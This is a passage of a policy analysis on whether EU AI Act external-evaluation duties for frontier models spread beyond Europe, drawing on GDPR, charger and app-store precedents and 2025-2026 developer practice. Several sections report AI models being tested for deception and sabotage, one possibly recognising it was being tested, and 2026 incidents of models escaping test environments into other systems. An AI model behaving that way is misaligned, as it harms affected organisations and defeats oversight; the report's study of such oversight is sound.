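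The report to Brussels in the last row results from a Californian rule, and the Code doesn't separately require it. The use of outside evaluators in the first row, by contrast, comes from the Code. A company that adopted the template everywhere would be following a mixture of the Californian rule and the Code, so only some of its practice would be a Brussels effect.

The template also makes the Code's example of 20 business days for testing a default minimum. It adds many things that evaluators should learn from the developer, such as whether training could have made the model's written reasoning misleading and whether the model has abilities that appear only with tools the evaluators didn't get. These questions are about the model itself, so the answers would be useful to regulators anywhere.

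A single text can't remove every difference between markets. A company needs at least two versions of its Model Report, because the public sees less of it than the AI Office does. For the published version, METR has the company describe and justify each redaction and keep the redacted text for five years. SB 53 has its own rules on whistleblowers, including monthly updates for an employee who has reported a concern. A European office could adopt these rules, but the Code doesn't require it to.

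The template shows that one document can serve two regimes, but not that any company has adopted such a document. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either set of rules and says it isn't what METR would recommend without regulation. The template also predates the Illinois law and would need additions to cover that law's yearly audit. A shared document is weak evidence of shared testing, because Engler's reasoning also implies that companies would reuse their documents everywhere.

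Even so, a shared document could make a staggered launch more awkward. The template places the full assessment, including the outside evaluators' work, before the company makes the model available "on the market", which in the Code refers to the EU. But it also requires the company to publish a model report by the time it gives a new frontier model to any third party other than evaluators, a rule METR takes from SB 53, and the report must describe how outside evaluators were involved. If the company launched in the United States four weeks before Europe, it would have to publish this description while the evaluators were still working. Neither the Code nor SB 53 would forbid the early launch, but American customers could see from the report that the company hadn't waited for the results.

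## What companies did under the GDPR and other EU rules

Companies also had to choose under earlier EU rules between one practice worldwide and different practices in different markets, and researchers have measured what many of them did. Most of this evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. Under it, a company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to handle someone's personal data. People can ask for a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected, have the data deleted or take it to a competing service. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

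Schwartz (2019) reported in *Global Data Privacy* that the GDPR was widely regarded as a privacy law for the whole world. Rustad and Koenig wrote in *Towards a Global Data Privacy Standard* that other countries, some American states and the major American data companies were bringing their policies into line with it. This claim combines the de jure Brussels effect (on countries and states) with the de facto effect (on companies). Only the companies' behaviour helps predict whether frontier developers will keep a single evaluation practice.

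Early evidence about companies was limited. In spring 2018 Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere, and commentators took this as a sign that keeping separate policies was too expensive. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, the legal scholar Frankenreiter doubted that two famous companies were typical. He wrote in the online magazine ProMarket that most observers relied on "little more than anecdotes".

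A Brussels effect can only appear where the GDPR doesn't apply, and that area is smaller than it seems. The GDPR covers businesses in the EU, even when their users live elsewhere, and foreign businesses that target people in the EU. It leaves out only foreign businesses dealing with people outside the EU. A woman in Kenya who uses a service run from Dublin has GDPR rights, so the company is legally required to respect them.

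### Trackers on 110,000 websites

Most websites load some content, such as advertisements, videos and tools that count visitors, from other companies' servers, and each request can pass on information about the visitor. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted at 33 points between May 2017 and November 2018. They estimated how far the number dropped when the GDPR took effect, allowing for each site's usual level and for the trend before and after. They did the same for domains that set cookies, the small files that let a site or an advertiser recognise a browser later.

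| Website's business | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Peukert and colleagues read the bottom row, which covers about 62% of the sample, as evidence of a Brussels effect, since these sites changed although no law required it. The change was small, however. An average site in this group contacted about 15 outside domains, so a 2.2% drop means roughly one domain fewer for every three sites.

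The drop was also temporary. By November 2018 these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of cookies had returned to its old level by October and then fell again, as it did in all four groups. Apple and Mozilla released browsers around that time that blocked many tracking cookies, though the researchers couldn't establish that this caused the later fall.

Because the GDPR reached so much of the web, Peukert and colleagues had no proper control group, and something else in May 2018 could have caused part of the drop. They checked one possible cause, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook's handling of user data, which broke that March. Requests to Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal. Piracy sites, whose operators have little reason to care about privacy law, showed no significant change. Both results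 make it more likely that the GDPR was the cause.

A more serious problem is that the sites in the bottom row may not have known they were outside the law. The researchers inferred a site's audience from its web address, language and traffic rankings, so an English-language site with a few readers in Spain could end up in this group. At the time, foreign businesses were very unsure how many European visitors would bring them under the GDPR. Some owners may have removed trackers because they feared a fine under a law that might apply to them, rather than because keeping two standards was inconvenient.

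### What American users were promised

Frankenreiter collected weekly versions of the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited sites in the United States and belonged to companies outside the EU. The other 336 were German and British sites that he used for comparison.

The average length of the American sites' privacy policies grew by 17% between April and July 2018, from 3,405 to 3,973 words, while that of the European sites' policies grew by 60%. But 133 of the 357 American sites added no new text in those months, and only 66 rewrote as much of their policies as Google and Facebook did.

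A longer policy doesn't necessarily give anyone more rights, so Frankenreiter also used a smaller sample of policies that researchers had scored by hand, with up to nine points for meeting GDPR requirements such as a right to have data deleted. The European sites' average rose from 1.6 in April 2018 to 6.1 in October. By then the 150 American sites in the sample averaged 3.0 for their European users and 1.2 for their American users. Fifty-two of them promised Europeans more than half of the nine items, and ten promised Americans that many.

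Companies used several methods to treat European users differently from others. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites three days before the GDPR took effect and left its American policy unchanged. Pinterest showed everybody the same text, but it gave the rights to see, correct and delete data only to users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could request erasure of their data. By January 2019 it was offering this only "in certain jurisdictions".

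In Frankenreiter's hand-scored sample, 58 of the 150 policies (39%) favoured Europeans. He concludes that most American services treat European and American users differently, but the sample supports this only for sites that had strengthened their protections after April 2018. The other 92 policies treated both groups alike, in many cases because the companies gave very little to anyone. At most ten of the 92 can have promised Americans more than half of the scored items.

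He also tested Bradford's explanation for why companies adopt a single standard, which is the cost of maintaining two. If that cost were decisive, sites with many European visitors should be more likely to give everyone the same rights. So should small sites, which have less business over which to spread the expense of sorting users by location. Among the 70 sites that had strengthened their protections, he found no significant link between the share of European visitors and giving everyone the same rights. Larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike, contrary to the theory.

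Frankenreiter estimates that a dating or adult site had about an 81% chance of adopting a uniform policy, compared with 24% for an online shop of the same size and European audience. He suggests that these businesses wanted to show customers they could be trusted, and that the largest companies may have hoped to convince American politicians that no new law was necessary. The percentages are rough because they are based on only 70 sites, but the cost of running two policies does not easily explain the pattern.

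The study measures what companies promise, and a company might treat people better or worse than it promises. The privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed dismissed the idea that companies quietly gave everybody the rights they promised only to Europeans. He acknowledges that his method misses changes in how websites are built, which Peukert's team measured. He also counts small and large sites equally. Four of the five largest online services adopted a worldwide policy, so the share of users who got the same terms as Europeans, at least on paper, was much larger than the share of companies that offered them.

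### The same text at three firms in four

A more recent study appears to contradict him. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, compared the privacy policies on companies' American and European websites and found that 75% of the companies used the same policy on both. They consider this consistent with the theory that companies avoid the cost of meeting different standards in different parts of the business.

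NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview with the two researchers, gives the sample as 177 firms and reports that they were more likely to extend requirements to Americans when these were cheap to meet. The strongest predictor of European-style protections for Americans, however, was a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suspects that staff there persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. She also thinks companies looked to the GDPR because the United States had no comparable federal law.

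This second explanation could apply to frontier developers, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in the EU. If lawyers in Dublin spend months preparing for the AI Office, their colleagues in San Francisco may come to see the European routine as normal. But legal uncertainty could also explain the finding. The GDPR covers data that a company handles in connection with the activities of an EU office, wherever the user lives, so a company with such an office might extend the protections because it isn't sure where its legal duty ends.

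The 75% figure also doesn't establish that companies treated users equally, because a company can show everyone the same policy and still give Europeans more rights, as Pinterest did. Davis himself told NYU Law that many American policies and some European ones still fell short of the GDPR.

### Why the results differ

The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, mainly because they measured different things. Peukert's team looked at the technical structure of websites, which visitors from every country often share. Removing an advertising tool from a shared page removes it for readers in Ohio as well as in Austria. Frankenreiter looked at legal rights, which a company can restrict to Europeans by adding one sentence. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that most companies used a common text, but such a text can still include that restriction.

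A company also saves much more by withholding the right to deletion from Americans than by designing a separate American page just to keep one more tracker on it. Each time a customer uses the right, staff have to process the request and the company loses data it could have sold or learned from, so the savings continue for as long as the company withholds it.

Frankenreiter cites work by Adrian Dabrowski and colleagues, who found that many websites set different cookies for EU visitors than for others. Websites can detect a visitor's location and adjust the page to match. Whether a company extended a change beyond the EU seems to have depended less on whether the change was technical or legal than on how much the company could gain by keeping the old practice elsewhere and how easily it could keep the two practices separate.

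On this evidence, the GDPR changed what companies offered some people outside the EU, most clearly at a few very large services. But companies did not apply it as a standard for everyone, and many people outside the EU still had weaker rights than Europeans. The drop in trackers was small and temporary, so it doesn't change this conclusion much.

### Microsoft and Facebook in 2018

In the weeks before the GDPR took effect, Microsoft announced that it would extend the main rights under the GDPR to its consumer customers worldwide. A customer in Brazil could then see, correct, delete or move personal data much as a customer in Belgium could. The decision also fit Microsoft's years of calls for a federal privacy law in the United States.

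Facebook users outside the United States and Canada used to have a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion of them, in regions such as Africa, Asia and Australia, to terms with its American company. The GDPR would have covered these users by law if they had stayed with the Irish subsidiary. Frankenreiter reports that some commentators thought Facebook did this mainly to avoid European enforcement.

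In the same weeks, Facebook was promising new privacy protections to everyone. Its policies looked the same around the world, but people in India could no longer take a complaint about their data to the Irish regulator. Microsoft's customers outside Europe didn't gain a European regulator either, since the company had given them GDPR rights voluntarily. Facebook's decision is more revealing because it made an effort to reduce its legal duties while still promising equal treatment.

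Facebook said it would use facial recognition only if people turned it on. Users in the EU did have to opt in, but the feature was already on for many Americans. The US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, included this among its allegations in a case that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019.

So a voluntary promise can have legal force at home even when the foreign rule that prompted it doesn't. If a frontier developer told American customers that outsiders test all its models before release, but released some without those tests, it might face a similar complaint, though a company could avoid that risk by promising less.

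### A charging port and an app store

The EU's common charger rule, adopted in 2022, requires new phones, tablets and several other devices sold in the EU to charge through a USB-C port from the end of 2024. Apple had argued against such a rule, but in September 2023 it replaced its Lightning connector with USB-C on the new iPhone in every country.

Two versions of the iPhone would have needed different parts and cables and separate stocks, and Apple would have gained little by keeping Lightning outside the EU. This looks like the de facto Brussels effect in its simplest form, although the EU rule may not be the only cause. Apple already used USB-C on its laptops and many of its tablets, and might eventually have switched the iPhone anyway, but the rule probably made it switch sooner.

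Apple's new products followed the EU standard everywhere. When the rule took effect, Apple stopped selling the remaining Lightning models, such as the iPhone 14, in its EU stores but kept them on sale for a while in other countries. It had already designed these phones and could still make money from them where they were legal.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law for a few very large platforms, known as gatekeepers. To comply, Apple began in March 2024 to let iPhone users in the EU install apps from other companies' app stores, and to let browsers there run on their own engines instead of Apple's. It kept its old rules in most other countries. Later that year, Apple delayed several new features in the EU and blamed the DMA.

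The phones come from the same factories, so production costs can't explain the difference. Apple earns commissions from its app store, and opening the iPhone to rival stores everywhere would put that income at risk. Apple's software can check where a user is and apply the appropriate rules. Running two systems is therefore worthwhile for Apple under Siegmann and Anderljung's comparison of costs. The market-by-market view predicts this kind of result for software, and the DMA is probably the best example supporting that view.

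### How external evaluation compares

The precedents differ from external evaluation in ways that affect how much we can learn from each. The number of developers in the last column is what the chairs assumed when they drafted the Code.

| | GDPR | Common charger | DMA | External evaluation under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is regulated | How companies handle personal data | A part of the device | How large platforms treat users and rivals | How a developer checks a model before EU release |
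| Who can observe compliance | Anyone, for policies and trackers; regulators, for much of the rest | Anyone with the device | Users, rivals and the European Commission | Mainly the AI Office and the evaluators |
| Do users hold rights? | Yes, each person does | Not individually, but every buyer gets the port | Yes, to certain choices, as do businesses on the platform | No |
| How many firms are covered | A very large number | All makers of the devices concerned | A handful | About 5 to 15 |
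| Cost of leaving the EU market | Low for a local newspaper, high for Google | The maker's EU sales | High for a whole platform, lower for one feature | High for good, lower for a few weeks or one model |

External evaluation is a procedure inside a company, and the GDPR also requires procedures, such as making some companies appoint a data protection officer or assess the risks before they start a dangerous kind of data processing. Meg Leta Jones and Margot Kaminski, whom Frankenreiter cites, thought companies might be more likely to extend such internal routines to everybody's data than to give everybody the same rights. This is plausible, because using a second routine for some people's data would mean training staff again. But none of the three studies measured whether companies did this, so the best-known research on the GDPR covers the parts of the law that least resemble external evaluation.

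Dating sites may have adopted European terms to win trust, which was possible because customers can read a privacy policy. Customers can't check an external evaluation this way, so a developer gains little reputation from a thorough test unless somebody publishes the details. Winning trust is therefore a weaker motive for developers, although Frankenreiter's evidence suggests that it explains worldwide GDPR policies better than costs do. Large business customers, who matter most to many developers, might still obtain the details under a confidentiality agreement.

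Users have no right to demand an external evaluation from a developer, in Europe or elsewhere. The developer therefore can't do what Pinterest did and restrict an existing right to Europeans. It also hears no complaints from individual customers if it quietly leaves the test out for another market, whereas people who asked for their data under the GDPR and got nothing knew they hadn't received it.

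Larger companies in Frankenreiter's sample were more likely to apply a single standard, and frontier developers are either very large or closely tied to companies that are. However, Peukert and colleagues found that less popular websites accounted for most of the drop in trackers. Apple's response to the DMA is another reason for caution, because rich companies can best afford to run two systems. There are so few frontier developers that a worldwide practice adopted by one would cover a sizeable part of the industry, whereas one website's policy hardly affects the total.

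When the GDPR took effect, some American newspapers blocked European readers because those readers brought in too little money to justify the effort of complying. A frontier developer is unlikely to leave the EU permanently, but it can withhold or delay a single model, much as Apple withheld individual features. Such partial exits cost much less than the complete exit Bradford describes.

### The closest precedents

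The common charger is the closest precedent for the test itself. Apple designed one port and used it in every new iPhone, and a developer can likewise use one set of test results in every country where it sells the model, since neither company would gain by doing the work twice. The comparison has two limits. A product that never has to meet the EU's rule can go on without it, as the older iPhones did. And a port works equally well in Nairobi and Paris, but a customer in Nairobi benefits from the test only if the developer acts on the findings there.

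The privacy policies are a better guide to how companies could handle the evaluation report. Companies found it easy to write one policy for everybody, but they could still decide by region who had rights under it and which authority could enforce those rights. Similarly, readers outside the EU could see the same evaluation summary as Europeans but have no regulator who could question what it left out.

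The release of a frontier model most resembles the case of Apple's app store. In both cases the company can separate markets with software, and it earns money for as long as it keeps the EU's rule out of other markets. Apple's gain continues year after year, and Apple could not have solved its problem by planning ahead. A developer's gain lasts only until the evaluators finish, and there is no gain if they start early enough.

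## What frontier developers have done since the EU duties began

Some information is public about how long outside evaluators get with a model before its launch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Anthropic gave them about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, before the Code of Practice existed. They again got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, when the EU duties applied and Anthropic had signed the Code. The Code gives four weeks as an example of an appropriate period.

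### Who signed and who refused

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed the whole Code. The signatory list that the European Commission (2025) published that August includes many other firms that are not frontier developers, such as Pleias, ServiceNow and Writer. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* also mentions IBM and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. Most of these companies will never have to arrange an external evaluation because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Safety and Security chapter is optional for companies that neither build models with systemic risk nor intend to. The expectation of external evaluation affects the releases of perhaps half a dozen of the 26.

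Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. He warned that it would hold back frontier AI in Europe, and cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". The remarks PPC Land quotes don't mention external evaluation, but it is an obvious example of what he objected to, since recital 114 of the Act accepts internal testing.

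xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", TechInformed reports. It therefore accepted the chapter that contains external evaluation and rejected the ones on transparency and copyright, so outside testing was probably not its main complaint. No Chinese developer was on the list at that point.

The European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. It was also patient at first, acknowledging in the General FAQ that companies might need some time to put every measure into practice because the Code had appeared only weeks before the duties began. A signatory that gave its evaluators too little time in autumn 2025 could cite this acknowledgment in its defence.

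### Eight models from 2025

In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared outside testing at eight companies with the Code's terms. It drew on the reports that developers publish with their models and on the companies' answers to a survey. The institute gives no length of access for Anthropic, so that figure in the table comes from Charnock and colleagues.

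| Developer and model | Release | Code in August 2025 | Outside evaluators | Subjects | Longest access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Signed | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Deception and other misaligned behaviour | About 1 week |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | Signed | Nine named groups | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, deception, autonomy, safeguards | 2 to 3 weeks |
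| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Signed | Not named | Weapons, cyber attacks, autonomy, effects on society | 3 to 5 weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | Signed one chapter | Not named | Not stated | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | Not on the list | A Chinese state research academy | General safety, scheming, cyber attacks | Not stated |
| Meta, Llama 4 | April 2025 | Refused | None mentioned | – | – |
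| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | Not on the list | None mentioned | – | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Not on the list | None mentioned | – | – |

The release dates limit what the table can show. Four of the eight models came out before 2 August 2025, and their developers have until August 2027 to make them comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began, so most of its outside testing must have taken place earlier. That leaves Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the only model from a signatory whose final weeks of testing fell wholly under the new duties. The table also omits Mistral, and it can't show how any of these companies test their models in late 2026.

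OpenAI had the widest range of evaluators, with nine groups testing GPT-5. METR examined whether the model could automate AI research, sabotage its developer's work or spread copies of itself beyond anyone's control. SecureBio tested it for biological risks, and Pattern Labs for network attacks. Apollo Research looked for deception, two other groups tried to break the safeguards, and British and American government institutes tested both abilities and safeguards. The ninth group was Microsoft's red team, which would hardly count as independent under the Code because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

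At least one of OpenAI's evaluators could use a version without refusal training. But OpenAI had to approve anything the evaluators published about the period before release, and it had the final say over what its own report on the model included. METR did publish its full report. The outside tests finished after OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely. The Code allows this because its deadline is the release in the EU, but the results came too late to warn anyone about risks from use inside the company.

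Google's arrangement only partly fits the Code. Its evaluators had three to five weeks, chose their own methods and worked with the safety filters switched off. But they couldn't see the model's internal workings, and Google's experts rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. The Code requires evaluators to reach their conclusions free from the developer's control, and raw results that Google's staff interpret would probably not meet that requirement.

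The Future of Life Institute's entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists only tests for misaligned behaviour, not for weapons or cyber attacks, which every signatory must also consider. Anthropic may have used other evaluators for those risks without naming them, or relied on the exemption for models similarly safe to an earlier one.

xAI and Z.ai report generous access, but for both the evidence is a survey answer. xAI says its evaluators had a version without refusal training or filters for more than five weeks. Z.ai says the same about the version, sets no limits on how often outsiders can query it, and lets them publish after release without approval. It worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the country's industry ministry. A government body can be independent of the company and still have reasons of its own to report gently on a national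 champion.

Outsiders may still have tested a model marked "none mentioned". Anyone can test Llama 4 or R1 after release, because Meta and DeepSeek publish the parameters. But that testing comes too late to affect the decision to release.

### How far evaluators' access falls short

The Code entitles evaluators to appropriate access but leaves open what this means for a particular model. Charnock and colleagues tried to make it more precise by defining three levels:

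- At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model, read its chains-of-thought, use a version without refusal training and switch the filters off. They also receive basic information such as the system prompt.
- At the middle level, they can also retrain the model on their own data, change how it selects words and see the probabilities behind each choice.
- At the highest level, they can inspect and alter the model's internal activity and read the developer's full internal test reports.

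Charnock and colleagues think that a signatory must offer at least the lowest level, for at least 20 business days. They also argue that a developer has little reason to withhold a version without refusal training before release. Evaluators get such a version after release under Measure 3.5 of the Code, and providing it a few weeks earlier costs about as much and is about as risky. This seems right, since Appendix 3.4 also lists such a version.

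On this measure, evaluators' access in 2025 fell short more in length than in depth. OpenAI's evaluators had most of the model access that the lowest level requires, but the longest anyone had was between half and three quarters of the 20 days. Anthropic's evaluators had a quarter of the 20 days or slightly less, based on a footnote in which Charnock and colleagues say that the two groups testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 had under a week.

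With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses using existing tests, but they rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat a failed run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 deceived testers unusually rarely, and Apollo Research raised the concern that it might have recognised that it was being tested. The British institute checked for such effects by changing features of the test environment and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed. Such checks take more rounds of testing than a week allows.

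The paper is less reliable on what the Code requires. It treats the Code's example of 20 business days as a requirement, but giving evaluators only a week is not automatically a breach. Charnock and colleagues also had to rely on public documents, and acknowledge that companies may give more access than they disclose. They write that no company appears to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, but xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given more than five weeks. Since xAI didn't name its evaluators, outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the paper's authors works for Pour Demain, a group that has since campaigned for full enforcement of the Act.

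The paper also contains some evidence that deep access began before the Code. By 2023, developers had already let outsiders retrain models on their own data and see word probabilities, at least in some form. No developer yet appears to have given external evaluators the highest level of access, full access to a model's internals, for a model whose parameters it keeps secret.

Several things could explain why the time didn't change between the two Anthropic models. The Commission couldn't yet enforce the duties and had told signatories that they could phase in the Code. Anthropic may also have considered Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly safe to one of its earlier models, in which case it needed no external evaluation for some risks. The comparison therefore shows that signing the Code didn't quickly lead Anthropic to give its evaluators four weeks, but not what happened once the Commission could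 impose fines.

### Companies that cite the Act

There is more data on what companies write about the Act than on how they respond to it in practice. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation's analysis, nearly half of the companies that mention the Act are headquartered outside the EU. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) probably reports the same research, but describes nearly half of the companies that cite the Act as having no legal obligation to follow it.

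These two descriptions aren't equivalent, because a company in Tokyo that sells a hiring tool in Germany has duties under the Act. If the researchers classified companies by headquarters, the share with no legal obligation must be smaller than Euronews suggests, and only the companies in that share could be examples of a Brussels effect.

Counting citations also can't show whether an insurer in Toronto mentions the Act because investors ask about regulation or because the Act led it to rewrite its rules for buying AI.

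The data also provides almost no evidence about external evaluation, because only a handful of the almost 3,000 firms in the analysis can be training frontier models. The rest have no reason to commission the tests in Appendix 3.5.

### The Commission's first questions

The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Both companies had told the Commission first, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*.

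KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, gave Claude real internet access instead of a simulation. An outside firm therefore took part in Anthropic's cyber testing by 2026, though this doesn't establish that Irregular was an independent evaluator in the Code's sense. Developers could also cite the incident as a reason for caution about deep access, since an evaluator's mistake can cause the harm that the evaluation is meant to prevent.

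In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how much access developers give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, how they protect models from theft and how they monitor them after release. It left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them for months.

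Press reports often put the number of recipients at more than 30, as in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), but that figure covers two subjects. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright. So only about 10 companies had to answer questions about external evaluation. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and mentions several Chinese companies.

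According to TVN24, Virkkunen also said that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation, and she stressed that evaluators need great expertise and enough time. The guidance may matter more than the questions, because each signatory previously had to decide for itself what the Code's loose wording on access and time meant. A company that gave its evaluators a week could say that it considered a week appropriate, which is harder to do now that the regulator has sent it guidance.

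The AI Office is doing something similar for the choice of evaluators. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, came out in October. Participants wanted clearer criteria for financial and management independence, which the Code defines only in general terms. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change. If it adopts a scoring system, other governments could use the scores too, and Christoph's idea of portable evaluations would become more realistic.

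The Commission has also begun to describe external evaluation as a legal duty. Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The workshop report's web page also traces the role of external evaluators to Article 55. Meta or a Chinese developer could still dispute this reading, since Article 55 doesn't mention outsiders. But a company that refuses external testing now knows that the regulator disagrees, and would have to be willing to argue the point in court.

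Virkkunen also told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

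In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. It cited unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission hasn't yet fined any developer.

Formal proceedings would probably start with an argument about whether the Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, and these models were still in testing. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Article 55 partly supports the Commission, since it mentions risks from a model's development. The case would be about failures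 of containment and risk assessment, so even if the Commission won, the ruling might not settle whether four weeks of outside testing is required.

In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three organisations including Pour Demain call on the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare about themselves, including evaluation results. They point out that the most demanding duties rest on these declarations. The Commission's request in August somewhat supports their case. Under the Code, a Model Report must already describe the access that external evaluators had, so if the Commission still had to ask, either the reports lacked detail or it was asking companies that had never sent one.

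### Did signing make a difference?

In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, all four companies that signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter reported outside testing, and only one of the four that didn't sign reported any. If signing and testing were unrelated, a split like this would occur about once in 14 times. The two are therefore probably connected, but the Code didn't necessarily cause the testing.

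Developers that already worked with outside evaluators gave up less by signing the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to government testing in 2024. Google's evaluators worked on a preview version from May 2025, two months before the final Code appeared. xAI released Grok 4 before it signed anything, so signing did not cause Grok 4's testing period, the longest in the comparison. The rule that developers must not store evaluators' data also matched Anthropic's existing practice, which the institute had recorded in its July 2025 edition.

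Joining the Seoul commitments of 2024 predicts which companies report outside testing about as well as signing the Code does. Six of the eight companies were among the first sixteen to join, including Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu, and all six except Meta reported outside testing. DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't among the sixteen, and the institute found no mention of outside testing for either. Each predictor has one exception, Meta for Seoul and Z.ai for the Code. Eight companies are too few to show which text mattered more, or whether both simply attracted developers already inclined to test.

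Comparing each company with itself over time would avoid much of this problem. The two Anthropic models allow such a comparison, though only for the months before enforcement. A good test would compare the access several signatories gave for a model in early 2025 with the access they gave for one in late 2026, and do the same for non-signatories. The AI Office may hold much of this information for the signatories, because it receives their full Model Reports and the public does not. If OpenAI gave evaluators 20 days with a recent model but described this only in its Model Report, outsiders would still believe it gives evaluators three weeks at most.

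### How the predictions have fared

There is little sign that outside testing moved towards the Code's terms in the last five months of 2025, as it should have if the EU had caused a single worldwide practice. Anthropic's evaluators still had about a week to test, and the two companies that reported the longest testing periods had arranged them before the duties began.

The prediction of market-by-market compliance doesn't fit 2025 well either. Anthropic and OpenAI sold their new models in Europe and elsewhere, and the published accounts describe one set of outside tests for each model, with no more extensive testing for the European release. The companies seem to have followed the same practice in every market, including the EU, and it fell short of the Code's example. Engler's argument assumed that companies would do the full evaluation work in Europe and save money by doing less elsewhere.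 In 2025 the EU wasn't yet enforcing the requirement to do that work, so companies couldn't save money by treating Europe differently.

This evidence best supports the view that outside testing spread for other reasons. That view explains why the testing came before the Code, why a Chinese company that hadn't signed reported it too, and why the terms hardly changed when the duties began. It also explains some of what happened in 2026. The most striking new access, METR's place inside Anthropic, followed a summer of incidents and goes beyond anything in the Code. But Meta is a problem for this view too, because its Seoul commitment apparently didn't lead to outside testing of Llama 4, or at least to any that Meta mentioned.

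From August 2026 the causes are much harder to separate. The Commission asked developers about evaluators' access in the last week of that month, and the pledges to let evaluators work inside AI companies came in September. The incidents could explain both the questions and the pledges. The Commission's questions might also have partly prompted the pledges, and the companies would have had little reason to say so publicly.

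The Commission's guidance on external evaluation allows a better test of the EU's influence. If signatories now give outside evaluators about four weeks with each new flagship model, up from one to three in 2025, the EU will be the most likely reason, because neither the Seoul commitments nor the American laws specify such a period. If they do the same for a model they don't plan to sell in Europe, that would show that the practice is worldwide rather than limited to Europe.

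## Testing of models released outside the EU

External testing of a model sold only outside the EU depends first on whether the AI Act applies to the model. The Act's duties start when a developer places the model on the EU market, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this condition. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

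### Placing on the market

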